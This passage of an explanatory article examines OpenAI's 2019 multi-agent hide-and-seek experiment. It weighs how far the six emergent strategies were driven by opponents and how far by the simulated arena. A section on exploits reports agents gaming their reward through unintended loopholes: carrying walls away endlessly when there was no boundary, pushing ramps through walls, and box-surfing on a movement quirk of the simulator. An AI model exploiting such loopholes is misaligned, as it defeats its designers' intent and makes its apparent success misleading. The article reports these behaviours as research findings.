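# Tool use in multi-agent hide-and-seek: did the opponents or the physical world drive it?

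## What was the hide-and-seek experiment, and what question does it bear on?

In 2019, researchers at the artificial-intelligence company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each agent had a ball-shaped body controlled by a neural network. Nobody told the agents how to play, and they earned no points for touching anything. The two teams still developed six strategies in turn over hundreds of millions of games. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Then the hiders built shelters out of boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Next the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

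*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes these strategies as "solely a result of the autocurriculum induced by multi-agent competition". An autocurriculum is a sequence of new tasks that learning agents create for one another by changing their behavior. When OpenAI announced the work, it named "the simple dynamics of hide-and-seek" as a cause alongside competition.

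"Solely" is a strong word, because the agents' strategies also depend on the objects in the arena. Seekers need ramps to learn to climb them, and hiders need boxes to wall themselves in. The question is how much of the growth in the agents' behavioral complexity came from the opponents and how much from the physical world. Behavioral complexity here means the number of distinct, coordinated steps and strategies in an agent's behavior. It has no agreed unit. Baker and colleagues count successive strategies, and they also track how far the agents move boxes and ramps and how many they lock.

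### The same question about animals

Biologists have argued over a version of this question since at least the 1960s, when they began to ask what large brains and flexible behavior are for. Most of their answers involve either ecological or social pressure. Ecological pressure comes from everything in the surroundings except other agents, including terrain, objects, food, and physics. Social pressure comes from other agents whose behavior responds to one's own.

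On the ecological view, as Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) describe it in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, intelligence is useful because food is hard to find and extract, because it varies by place and season, or because a large territory is hard to manage. Tool use fits this view. According to *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, primates that use tools or dig, crack and pry for their food tend to handle objects in more complex ways than other primates. Complex handling evolved together with brain size, even after correcting for foraging group size.

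The classic statement of the social view is *The social function of intellect* (1976) by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who credits an earlier paper by Alison Jolly. Humphrey starts from the puzzle that apes solve hard problems in the laboratory, yet nobody seems to have seen them need that ability in the wild. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal, and Humphrey suspects that a good stock of such techniques can even replace intelligence. Robinson Crusoe faces plenty of practical problems alone on his island, but Humphrey writes that the arrival of Man Friday "really made things difficult for Crusoe".

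A companion is harder to deal with than a termite mound because the companion reacts. A social animal has to predict what others will do from fleeting, ambiguous evidence that changes partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compares this to chess, where each move opens several possible replies and the player has to think ahead through them. He adds that the comparison leaves out sympathy, since social animals also take on some of their partners' goals. He argues that the pressure could reinforce itself, because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community. If outwitting them brings more offspring, heritable cleverness spreads, the average rival gets cleverer, and the same level of cleverness is no longer enough. Humphrey calls this a "ratchet". He expects it to stop only when intelligence becomes a burden, most likely because settling social arguments takes too much time.

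Even this account begins with ecology. Humphrey thinks early humans came to live in unusually complex societies after they moved onto the savanna, where technical knowledge was more useful than before and worth a long education. The physical environment made these societies worthwhile, and living in them then placed demands on intellect.

The evidence from living species does not settle the matter. Some of it favors ecological explanations. MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, and Cauchoix and Chaine report that among the primates, scores correlated with the breadth of a species' diet but not with its social organization. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* summarizes a meta-analysis by Powell and colleagues, which found that brain size was associated with home range, diet and activity period, but not with group size. The newest result of this kind concerns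 octopuses, squids and cuttlefish, many of which live alone and die after breeding once. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, but no measure of sociality predicted brain size.

But there is also considerable evidence for the social explanation. In mammals, the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, correlates with group size. A recent meta-analysis cited by Basava and colleagues found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition whether the studies compared species, individuals within a species, or animals at different stages of development. Most of those studies were on mammals and birds. Cauchoix and Chaine describe work on the crow family which suggests that "intelligence" may be too broad a category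 for a single explanation. Clark's nutcrackers, which live off stored food, do best on spatial tasks, whereas the highly social pinyon jays do best on tasks that mimic social problems. A third proposal, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, is that large brains help animals cope with new conditions, whether social or ecological.

Nearly all of this work has two weaknesses. It is correlational, because nobody can rerun the history of primates without the other primates. Much of it also uses the volume of the brain, or of some part of it, as a stand-in for what the animal can do, an assumption that *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* identifies in both the social and the ecological theory. A simulation avoids both problems, because the experimenter can remove the opponents or the ramps, train again, and watch the behavior itself. Humphrey saw some of the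 appeal in 1976. His postscript proposes testing animals against a computer-steered "social robot", so that the animal could reach its goal only by adjusting to conditions that its own behavior kept changing.

A drawback of the experiment is its distance from biology. "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine in *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, though he saw "some analogous patterns". The agents don't reproduce or starve, and they have no rank to climb or allies to lose. Such opponents may not exert a social pressure in Humphrey's full sense.

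### Learning from reward, and from opponents

The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. The policy is the learned function, here a neural network, that uses what the agent observes to assign a probability to each possible action. The agent then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the network so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more probable.

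Future reward counts for slightly less than immediate reward. One complete game is an episode, and the quantity that each agent's training pushes upward is the expected value of the discounted return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at timestep t and γ is a number just below 1. Baker and colleagues set γ to 0.998. With that value a point loses half its worth only after about 346 timesteps, longer than a whole game of hide-and-seek, so an agent has reason to prepare now for a payoff much later.

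The method can only reinforce what an agent happens to do. To get into a shelter by ramp, a seeker has to find the ramp, drag it to the right wall, climb it and jump, and it gets no reward for doing only the first half. Random movement will rarely produce the whole sequence. A common remedy is a curriculum of tasks ordered from easy to hard, so that each new behavior is a short step from the last, but a designer has to invent all those tasks.

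Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call this bottleneck "the problem problem" and argue that other learners can remove it. Their example is a solitary player who puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the grid, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the exercise becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia. The grid is the same, but every good plan by one player now creates a new problem for the other.

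Leibo and colleagues' term autocurriculum means a self-generated sequence of challenges that arises when interacting units adapt to one another. They define a challenge as any change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. For example, if the hiders learn to build shelters, chasing stops earning the seekers points. Training then moves the seekers away from chasing, so they try other things even if they aren't curious. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They apply the framework to both learning and biological evolution, and they read Humphrey's theory as another autocurriculum, in which individuals need to become cleverer as their companions do.

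Autocurricula in machine learning usually come from self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is then always about the right strength, and the copies will learn to exploit any weakness in the agent's policy. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo both learned this way.

However, self-play does not always produce lasting progress. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favors rock, the opponent learns to play paper, the first player then learns scissors, and the opponent switches to rock, which restarts the cycle. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". A policy that loses the ability to beat its older versions can get stuck in the same kind of cycle in a much richer game, so successful self-play systems usually train against a varied set of past opponents.

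### Why the game is a mixed case

Go and rock-paper-scissors both have an opponent who adapts, but Go offers an enormous number of positions to explore, while rock-paper-scissors offers only three gestures. So an adapting opponent isn't enough for growth, at least when players can do almost nothing to each other. A Go board without a second player isn't enough either.

Hide-and-seek ties competition between agents to the physical world more closely than most games do. The score depends only on which agents see each other, but nearly every way of changing it involves physical things. A hider can use a box to block both sight and passage. A ramp is useful to a seeker because the seeker's body can roll up it. These possibilities for action, called affordances, come from the simulator regardless of what the opponents do. The opponents' behavior determines which affordances are worth learning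 about, and when.

This also makes the case unusual compared with those in the debate about animals, where tool use mostly counts as evidence for ecological pressure. Humphrey plays down tool use for that reason. In OpenAI's arena, tool use appeared in a contest between learners that had no food to find and no weather to survive.

### The rules

The games take place in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid bodies. Each game has 1 to 3 hiders, 1 to 3 seekers, 3 to 9 movable boxes (at least 3 of them elongated), 2 movable ramps, and rooms and walls that no agent can move. All of this is generated anew for each game, including the starting positions. This variation between training games is called randomization, and because of it, an agent that follows a fixed routine and ignores the layout won't do well.

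A game lasts 240 timesteps. The first 40 percent, or 96 timesteps, is a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run or rearrange the arena.

Agents have three kinds of action and can use all of them in the same timestep:

- *Move*: apply a force to their own body, forward, backward or sideways, and turn.
- *Grab*: attach themselves to the nearest object for as long as they keep the action switched on.
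- *Lock*: fix an object in place, or release it again.

Agents can grab or lock an object only when it is close by and in front of them. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the seekers can't move a box that the hiders have locked.

Each agent receives the position and velocity of other agents and objects, and the size of boxes, only when they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Thirty range sensors spaced evenly around its body measure the distance to the nearest surfaces. It also receives information about which agents belong to which team and how much of the preparation phase is left. These inputs make perception easier, because the agents don't have to work out from an image that a box is a single object with edges and a location.

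All members of a team get the same reward. At each timestep after the preparation phase, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Every seeker gets the opposite. During the preparation phase, everyone gets 0.

An agent also gets −10 if it goes too far outside the play area, a square with sides of 18 meters. Baker and colleagues say only that the penalty keeps behavior within a reasonable space, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that early builds of the arena had no boundary. In those builds, the hiders learned to pick up a wall during their head start and back away from the seekers forever, holding the wall in front of them.

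Agents get no reward for using objects, whether by touching, moving, locking or climbing onto a box, or for visiting a new part of the arena. In earlier work on machine tool use, as Baker and colleagues point out, researchers rewarded agents for tasks that required tools. In hide-and-seek, a box can help an agent earn reward only by affecting who sees whom.

### One game in numbers

In an example game with two hiders and one seeker, nobody scores for the first 96 timesteps. The hiders use that time to push boxes into the doorways of a room, but they leave one gap.

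At timestep 97 the seeker starts to move. It happens to be facing the gap and immediately sees one of the hiders. The other is hidden in a corner, but both hiders get −1 per timestep for 20 timesteps, until the exposed hider drags another box across the gap. From timestep 117 to 240 the seeker sees nobody, and both hiders get +1 per timestep.

Each hider ends the game with −20 + 124 = 104 points, and the seeker ends with −104. Each hider's total is about 71 when discounted to the start of the game.

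If the hiders had closed the gap during the preparation phase, they would have scored +1 on all 144 timesteps that count. Twenty timesteps would have changed from −1 to +1, so each hider would have gained 40 points from moving one box earlier, even though moving it during preparation earned no reward at the time. The box would have helped much less against a seeker that never went looking. If a hider had crossed the boundary during the scoring period, a single penalty of −10 would have canceled ten timesteps of successful hiding.

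The hiders are also rewarded as a team, so if a seeker sees one of them, they all score badly, even a hider that has built itself an excellent shelter.

### The learner

In that game, moving a box during preparation leads to reward only dozens of timesteps later, after the agents have done many other things. This makes it difficult to determine during training that moving the box contributed to the reward.

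It uses a second neural network, the critic, which predicts how much discounted reward an agent can still expect from the current situation. Suppose that the critic predicts 20 points for a hider while a doorway stands open, and 35 after the hider has pushed a box into it. The push itself earned no reward. But the prediction has jumped, and the training method computes the jump as

reward + γ × new prediction − old prediction = 0 + 0.998 × 35 − 20 ≈ 14.9.

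A positive number means that things turned out better than expected, so the push becomes more probable in similar situations. The method, generalized advantage estimation, adds up these surprises over the timesteps that follow an action and gives less weight to later ones. With the settings Baker and colleagues used, the weight halves about every 13 timesteps, so a surprise 50 timesteps later gets only about 7 percent of full weight. For actions early in the preparation phase, the learning signal therefore comes mainly from the critic's estimate of how promising a position is, and hardly at all from the points themselves.

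That may be why it helps to give the critic privileged information. During play, an agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations and memory. The critic receives the complete state of the arena, including agents and objects hidden from the players by walls or distance, so it can account for whether a shelter is actually closed. It receives this information only during training and does not choose actions. Baker and colleagues found this information critical to the agents' progress at the scale they used.

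The policy then changes by an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, whose main idea is to take small steps. Say that a hider in a certain position grabs a nearby box with probability 0.10, and that this has gone better than expected. PPO raises the probability, but once it has grown by a fifth, to 0.12, the training objective offers nothing for raising it further on the evidence of the same games. If the action had gone badly, the limit would lie at 0.08. In symbols, the algorithm maximizes the average of

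min( ℓA, clip(ℓ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ),

where A is the summed surprise for an action, called its advantage, and ℓ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. "Clip" means that a ratio above 1.2 counts as 1.2 and one below 0.8 as 0.8. The limit protects the policy from lurching after a few lucky games. The agents then play new games with the updated policy, and the process repeats.

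In all the main experiments, a single set of network parameters controls every agent on both teams, so anything the network learns about boxes as a hider is also available to it as a seeker. Each agent applies the shared policy to its own observations, which include its role, and keeps its own memory. All six strategies still appeared when each agent had its own parameters, but the agents needed more games to reach them.

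The policy network first passes each object through a small function shared by all objects of its type, with one function for boxes and another for ramps. An attention mechanism then relates the objects to one another and weighs what matters about each at the moment, and the network averages the results. Averaging makes the order of the objects irrelevant and lets their number vary, so the same network can handle three boxes or nine. At this stage the network also excludes objects the agent cannot see. A memory component called an LSTM can carry information about them from earlier timesteps, which allows the agent to act on a box that is no longer in view.

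The network is tiny by the standards of 2026, with 1.6 million parameters, but it needed a lot of training. The default version played 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion timesteps, before the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. This took 34 hours of computing spread over many machines. Two more strategies emerged after that.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. Its agents start with general prior knowledge, see the arena through first-person images generated by a neural network, and keep written playbooks that they revise as they play. They also learn multi-step tool use and defenses against it, but without millions of games. *AgentGarten* cautions against treating the difference as a simple efficiency ratio, because the two ways of learning have so little in common. The result is also weaker evidence on what drives tool use, because an agent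 with general knowledge may well know what a ramp is for before it meets its first opponent. The 2019 agents had no such knowledge, and in their earliest games they ran forward and backward around the arena.

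## Which strategies appeared, and what made each one possible?

Over close to 500 million games, the agents went through six phases: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, ramp defense, box surfing and surf defense. Thor Benson (2019) reported in the online magazine Inverse that the sequence took five days, with about 4,000 games running at once.

Every change of phase had two causes. The other team learned something that made the old strategy lose, and the arena contained something that a new strategy could use. If seekers learn to get over walls, for example, hiders need a new plan, but they can only find one if something in the arena can stop a climber. The arena here includes rules such as the lock and the preparation phase, which aren't physics in the ordinary sense but stay the same whatever the opponents do.

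### From running to forts

In the first phase, the seekers learn to chase the hiders and keep them in view, and the hiders learn to run away. Each team only has to beat random movement, which loses as soon as the other team does anything purposeful. The arena contributes very little at this point beyond agents that can move and fixed walls they can hide behind.

Running is a weak strategy for a hider because a seeker scores by seeing a hider, not by catching one. Speed protects a hider only if it gets behind something opaque. As the seekers get better at chasing, the hiders' reward falls.

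After about 25 million games, the hiders start to build forts. During the preparation phase, they push boxes into doorways or combine them with existing walls until a closed barrier surrounds them, then lock the boxes in place. The smallest version of this appears in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, a 2023 paper that uses a reduced arena with one room, one box and one ramp. The hiders close off the room by putting the box in the doorway and locking it.

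The hiders need a closed fort because the seekers chase them. A single box in the line of sight would be enough against a stationary seeker, but a moving seeker will go around it. The arena makes a closed fort possible because its boxes block both sight and passage but are light enough to drag, and the hiders can arrange them while the seekers are still frozen.

The lock matters just as much, because seekers can grab objects too and could otherwise pull the box back out of the doorway. Once a hider locks the box, the seekers can't move it.

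Forts are also fairly easy to learn in small steps, because boxes are useful even before a fort is finished. If a badly placed box blocks a seeker's view for only ten timesteps, every hider gains 20 points, and training makes such clumsy box-pushing a little more likely.

### Ramps, and what to do about them

Chasing doesn't help the seekers against a closed fort, because they get −1 per timestep for as long as they can't see inside. After another 75 million games, they learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in.

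Seekers can use ramps to get into forts because the ramps are movable, a seeker's body can roll up the slope, the top of the slope is high enough to get over the barrier, and the forts have no roof. If any one of these conditions had been different, a closed fort might have been the final strategy.

Ramp use took three times as many additional games as fort building, probably because a partly completed attempt earns nothing. A seeker that has dragged a ramp most of the way to the fort still gets −1 per timestep. The seekers therefore depend on lucky games, such as those in which a ramp happens to start beside the right wall. Designers can make such starts more common. The 2023 paper on the reduced arena mentions an earlier training method that favors starting positions with the ramp already against the wall and the agents next to it, so they only have to climb.

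Forts also came before ramps in *AgentGarten*. In its recorded run, which had five games per round, the hiders built a shelter by round 4 and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. One seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. These agents started with general knowledge, so the order may depend less on how hard ramps are to understand than on when they become useful. Seekers have little reason to climb until the hiders close the easier way in. But this is only one run, and ramps may also have come later because climbing a wall takes more precise control than moving a panel.

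The hiders in the 2019 experiment learned to counter the seekers' use of ramps after only about 10 million more games. Before building their fort, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Quanta Magazine also shows hiders taking ramps into the fort. The seekers gave them a reason to do this, since a wall no longer keeps out a seeker that can climb. The arena made it possible because hiders can move and lock ramps with the same actions they use on boxes, there are only two ramps, and the seekers have to wait while the hiders secure them.

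This was the quickest transition, probably because the hiders had so little to learn. They had been dragging and locking boxes for about 85 million games, and to defend against ramps they only had to drag and lock those too.

The dates are approximate. The three intervals add up to 110 million games, but Baker and colleagues give 132.3 million for ramp defense in their separate measurements of training speed. Agents adopt a new strategy gradually, so the date depends on the run and on how much of their behavior must show the strategy before it counts as learned.

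A ramp locked at the edge of the arena can't be moved, but seekers can still climb it. They took far longer to find this weakness.

### Box surfing

With the ramps out of reach of the forts, the hiders seemed to have won. After the fourth phase the researchers suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn. They kept training anyway, and after about 380 million games in total, some 270 million after ramp defense, the seekers found a way in. It works like this:

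1. A seeker drags an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps at the edge of the play area.
2. It climbs the ramp and moves onto the top of the box. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp.
3. Standing on the box, it grabs the box.
4. It uses its ordinary movement action. This pushes the seeker's body, and the box moves along with it.
5. It rides to the fort, where it can look over the barrier or drop inside.

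The fourth step would not work in the real world. When a person standing on a crate pushes against it with their feet, the crate pushes back with equal force. These forces cancel out for the person and crate together, so the crate doesn't carry its rider across the room. Jerky movements can shift it a little because of friction, but to travel far, the person has to push against something that isn't part of the load, usually the floor.

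The agents in hide-and-seek don't push against anything. Their movement action applies a force directly to their own bodies, and the simulator applies it whether or not they are touching the ground. Call this force F, the friction between box and floor f, and the masses of the seeker and the box m and M. Once the grab has joined the two, they accelerate together at

a = (F − f) / (m + M).

A box slides if the push on it, F, is larger than the friction, f. When a person standing on a crate pushes it, the forces they exert on each other cancel, leaving no force to overcome the friction.

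The simplification spares the agents from having to learn to walk. It is harmless on the ground, where a sliding agent looks much the same whether or not its feet produce the force. The difference appears only when an agent stands on an object it is also holding, which the rules allowed.

Box surfing is therefore ordinary dragging done from on top of the box. The seekers had used the same two actions, grab and move, since they first learned to fetch a ramp. They lacked experience of being on top of a box, and ramp defense had made that experience rarer. A seeker had to bring a box to a distant ramp that no longer seemed useful, get on top of the box and hold on before it gained anything. That may explain much of the long wait before box surfing appeared.

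The researchers had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, and none of the first four phases surprised them. But Baker told Benson, "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge." OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the team "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. They had thought of ramps as the seekers' tool for getting over walls and of boxes as the hiders' building material. They hadn't noticed that the way they had programmed movement also let agents use a box as a vehicle.

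The last phase is surf defense, which Quanta Magazine dates to 458 million games. The hiders now lock the ramps and every box, including the boxes they don't need for the fort. This extra work is useful because the seekers ride boxes. The arena allows this defense because a seeker can't move a locked box, whether from on top of it or from beside it.

But surf defense takes a lot of time, so the same policy can stop surfers in one game and run out of time in the next. A lone hider in an arena with nine boxes and two ramps has 96 timesteps for eleven objects, or fewer than nine per object, and it still has to build a fort. Three hiders in an arena with three boxes and two ramps have a combined 288 timesteps for five objects, or about 58 per object.

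### The two contributions side by side

The table lists both causes for each phase. The first column gives the approximate total number of games played when the phase began.

| Phase | What the opponents did to defeat the old strategy | What the arena made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing (from the start) | Seekers began to pursue hiders that moved at random, and hiders began to flee | Free movement; fixed walls that block sight |
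| Fort building (25 million) | Seekers chased well enough to keep running hiders in view | Solid boxes that hiders can drag; doorways to close; locks that seekers can't undo; time to build |
| Ramp use (100 million) | Hiders closed themselves in, out of reach of a chase | Movable ramps that seekers can climb; forts without roofs |
| Ramp defense (110 million) | Seekers climbed into the forts | Ramps that hiders can drag away and lock during preparation |
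| Box surfing (380 million) | Hiders locked the ramps far from the forts | Locked ramps that seekers can still climb; unlocked boxes; a movement force that doesn't depend on the ground |
| Surf defense (458 million) | Seekers rode boxes to the forts | Boxes that hiders can lock before the seekers move |

The opponents' behavior explains the order and timing of the strategies better than the arena does. Boxes and ramps were always available, and the simulator applied the same movement force in the first game as in the 380 millionth, so in principle a seeker could have surfed on a box from the start. But seekers could chase hiders who were still running around in the open, and they could take a ramp to the fort while the ramps were still free. Box surfing became worth the effort only after the hiders had blocked both of these easier methods.

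The opponents explain much less about what the new strategies were. Seekers began riding on boxes after hiders locked the ramps, but they found that particular answer because of how the simulator applies force. If agents had needed to push against the floor to move, ramp defense might well have been the final phase, as the researchers expected. Similarly, hiders facing good chasers would have needed a way to stay out of sight in any arena, but they built forts because this one had boxes that agents could lock in place.

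The table is a reconstruction from the rules and the agents' behavior. It lists what each strategy used, which isn't quite the same as what it needed. Without ramps, for example, the seekers might have found another way over the walls.

### Exploits that ended the contest, and exploits that extended it

Box surfing exploits a property of the simulator that the designers did not intend. The agents found several other exploits, one of which stopped the sequence of strategies very early.

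In the early builds without a boundary, the hiders always won by carrying a wall and backing away behind it. The wall blocked the seekers' view, and with unlimited space the hiders never had to stop.

The designers put walls around the play area and added the penalty for agents that go too far outside it. Accounts differ on how common the exploit was. Packt Hub, a technology news site that reproduced the captions to OpenAI's videos, gives a milder version, in which hiders without the penalty learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run with it endlessly.

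Where the hiders did learn the exploit, new strategies stopped appearing, even though the game still had learning opponents, movable objects and the same rewards. The seekers lost every game, so they were under the greatest possible pressure to adapt, but they had no way to counter the exploit in that arena. Pressure from an opponent therefore leads to a new strategy only if a counter-strategy exists and the learners can find it.

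Two further exploits involved ramps. Hiders learned to remove a ramp from the game by pushing it through the outer wall at certain angles. This is a more thorough defense than locking the ramp, because no one can use a ramp outside the arena to get onto a box. It was possible because the simulator sometimes lets solid bodies pass through each other when they are pushed hard enough. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward.

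The designers removed endless running, which ended the game, and left in box surfing, which made it more interesting. That was a sensible choice, but it means the six phases resulted partly from people adjusting the arena so that competition could continue, and not from competition alone.

### How the researchers identified the phases

The phases are partly visible in the agents' scores. Hider reward falls as seekers learn to chase, rises when hiders build forts, falls again when seekers use ramps, and recovers when hiders learn to defend against them. But the two teams' rewards are exact opposites, so the curve shows only which side is ahead. Evenly matched beginners produce the same score as evenly matched experts. As OpenAI points out, a flat curve may mean that both sides are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving.

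The final phase shows most clearly that rewards alone are a poor guide to when a new strategy appears. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered surf defense. Baker and colleagues think this is likely because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. The reward curve also averages over games with different numbers of hiders and boxes, and the seekers can keep getting better at surfing while the hiders are learning to stop it.

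Ratings like those used in chess would solve part of this. They compare current agents with earlier ones, so they can show that a team has become stronger, but not whether it invented something new or got better at what it already did.

Baker and colleagues therefore measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. The seekers are frozen during preparation, so any movement or locking then must be the hiders' work. When hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation. They lock ramps when they learn ramp defense, and still more boxes when they learn surf defense.

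*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) used the same idea to separate the two ramp phases. Seekers who use ramps have to drag them to wherever the hiders have barricaded themselves, which increases the total distance ramps travel in a game. Hiders who defend against ramps have to drag them away while the seekers are still frozen, which increases the distance ramps travel during preparation.

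These measures also have gaps. OpenAI notes that the distance an object has moved doesn't show its direction. A ramp moved ten meters toward a fort registers the same distance as one moved ten meters away, and a box that a seeker rides across the arena can register as much movement as one it drags. The measures can show when behavior changed, but someone still has to watch the games to see what the agents are doing. The researchers named the six phases and set their boundaries by interpreting both the measures and the games.

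### How reliably the phases appear

The curves for the main experiment come from three training runs, enough to show that the sequence was not a single accident but too few to estimate how often a run would get stuck along the way.

*SRL* (2023), a paper on a system for large-scale training, repeated the experiment with the same arena, network and training settings. Its agents again went from running and chasing to building forts, then to ramp use and ramp defense, and they reached ramp defense up to five times faster than in the original. The replication confirms the first four phases, but it isn't fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both projects. *SRL* tracks the agents only as far as ramp defense, so it doesn't show whether box surfing would recur.

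In another experiment in the same paper, the playground had twice the area but the game stayed the same length. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn ramp defense. They had to search a larger space for boxes and ramps, and the hiders had no extra time to move them.

Kanitscheider and Edwards report the most informative numbers on reliability. Kanitscheider had also worked on the original experiment. Their arena had one room in the corner, two boxes, one ramp, two hiders and two seekers. They lengthened its sides from 6 meters in an earlier version to 9, so that new skills would be harder to find, and doubled the length of the game to 160 timesteps to give the agents time to cross the larger space. They trained at least eight runs for each condition.

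Hiders learned early to barricade themselves in every condition. When boxes and ramps started in random places, only 60 percent of the runs reached ramp use, and only 25 percent reached ramp defense. In the other 40 percent, seekers faced barricades and had a ramp that could have got them over, but they didn't learn to use it. Kanitscheider and Edwards attribute the difficulty to chance, because an agent has to discover by accident that moving an object in a certain way is an advantage, and this is less likely in a larger arena.

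Kanitscheider and Edwards then made such accidents more likely by adding a second learning system, the teacher, which chose where the two boxes and the ramp stood at the start of each game. The teacher was rewarded for arrangements where two separately trained critics gave different predictions of how well the agents would do, since a difference suggests that there is still something to learn. It controlled only these starting positions, and the agents still learned by playing against each other for the same rewards. For a fair comparison, the researchers tested the agents with randomly placed objects rather than the teacher's arrangements. Every run with the teacher reached ramp use, and 89 percent reached ramp defense.

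## What happens when the opponents are taken away?

Removing the opponents from hide-and-seek to test what they contribute leaves the remaining agents with nothing to learn. A hider without seekers collects 144 points in every game, whether it builds a fort or spins on the spot, so training doesn't reinforce one action over another.

Baker and colleagues therefore had to replace the reward for winning. They kept the same kind of arena but rewarded the agents only for exploration, which had earned nothing in hide-and-seek. This approach, called intrinsic motivation, rewards an agent for reaching new or unpredictable states, without any external task.

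### Rewarding novelty

The main method was count-based exploration, which keeps a tally of how often the agent has reached each state of the arena. The reward is

0.1 / √N(S),

where S is the current state and N(S) is the number of visits to it so far. For example:

- On the 1st visit to a state, the agent gets 0.1 / √1 = 0.1.
- On the 100th visit, it gets 0.1 / √100 = 0.01.

The agent gets little reward for reaching familiar states, so training steers it toward arrangements it has rarely produced. Positions in the arena vary continuously and almost never repeat exactly, so the count of visited states has to treat nearly identical arrangements as the same state.

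A lot depends on what the experimenter includes in the state. Baker and colleagues tried three versions:

- one agent, with only the positions of the boxes in the state
- one agent, with the rotation and velocity of the boxes added
- one to three agents, with the full state of the arena

When the state description included only box positions, the agent learned to get around the arena and regularly pushed boxes. When it covered the full state, the agents moved boxes much less.

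Some arithmetic suggests why. If the tally divides the floor into 100 squares and tracks only the position of a single box, there are 100 possible states, and the agent can reach a new one only by pushing the box into another square. Adding 8 directions that the box can face and 25 combinations of speed and heading raises the total to 20,000 states, or 200 for each square. The agent can then reach many new states by nudging and turning the box within one square. If the tally also includes the agent's own position, the agent can reach new states by walking around without touching the box.

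Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, which was designed for large state descriptions and doesn't need a tally. It uses two neural networks. One has random parameters that never change, and it turns each state into a list of arbitrary numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the states the agent has visited. Its error is larger for unfamiliar states, so the error can serve as the reward. With the full state, this method did slightly better than counting.

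In its announcement, quoted in *AI bots learn to use tools while playing hide-and-seek*, OpenAI contrasts shelter building in hide-and-seek with the behavior of novelty-driven agents, which move objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion". It predicts that competition will be the more scalable way to produce skills relevant to humans as environments get larger and more complex. Baker and colleagues give the related reason that count-based exploration requires a person to pick out the parts of the state that matter, while self-play does not.

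### A contest against curiosity

The comparison shows that movable objects and a reward for novelty, at least in these two forms, are not enough to produce purposeful building. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the opponents.

The main problem is that removing the opponents also removed the goal of controlling who sees whom. An agent with nobody to hide from has no use for a shelter, so we can infer little from the lack of shelters about whether it could have learned to build one. Transfer tests are the way to check whether these agents learned useful skills anyway. The reward had to change somehow, because a lone hider's score never varies, but the experiment still compares two goals as much as it compares having opponents with having none.

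The novelty reward also put the agents under little ecological pressure. They could not go hungry, and nothing in the physical world required them to take any of the many actions it allowed. A fairer comparison would have replaced the seekers with a physical threat, such as a storm that a hider could survive only behind a closed wall.

The novelty-driven runs also used different starting positions. In hide-and-seek, agents and objects could start anywhere in the arena, but here Baker and colleagues restricted them to a quarter of it. This left more to explore, because when starting positions cover the whole arena, an agent sees many arrangements without doing anything. The restriction probably helped the novelty-driven agents by making it novel to carry boxes into the empty part of the arena, but it also meant that the two groups trained on different distributions of games.

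The measure was how far agents and boxes moved, which is as poor a guide to purpose here as it was in hide-and-seek. An agent that pushes a box around all game produces far more movement than a hider that drags one into a doorway and locks it. In the version with only box positions, the agent earned novelty only by moving boxes, so the measure was nearly the same as the reward and a high score was close to guaranteed.

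In the runs with two or three novelty-driven agents, the agents shared an environment but did not compete. They could get in each other's way and push the same boxes, yet nothing like hide-and-seek's strategies appeared. This fits the view that other agents matter when their goals conflict with one's own, and that their presence alone is not enough. However, these runs also used the full state, which reduces box movement by itself, so the effect of having other agents present is impossible to isolate.

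OpenAI's prediction about larger environments goes furthest beyond the data. The main thing that grew from one version to the next was the description of the arena that the novelty reward used, and the arena itself did not become physically richer. A bigger world could plausibly cause the same trouble, since it also has more states.

### Separating the rival from the reward

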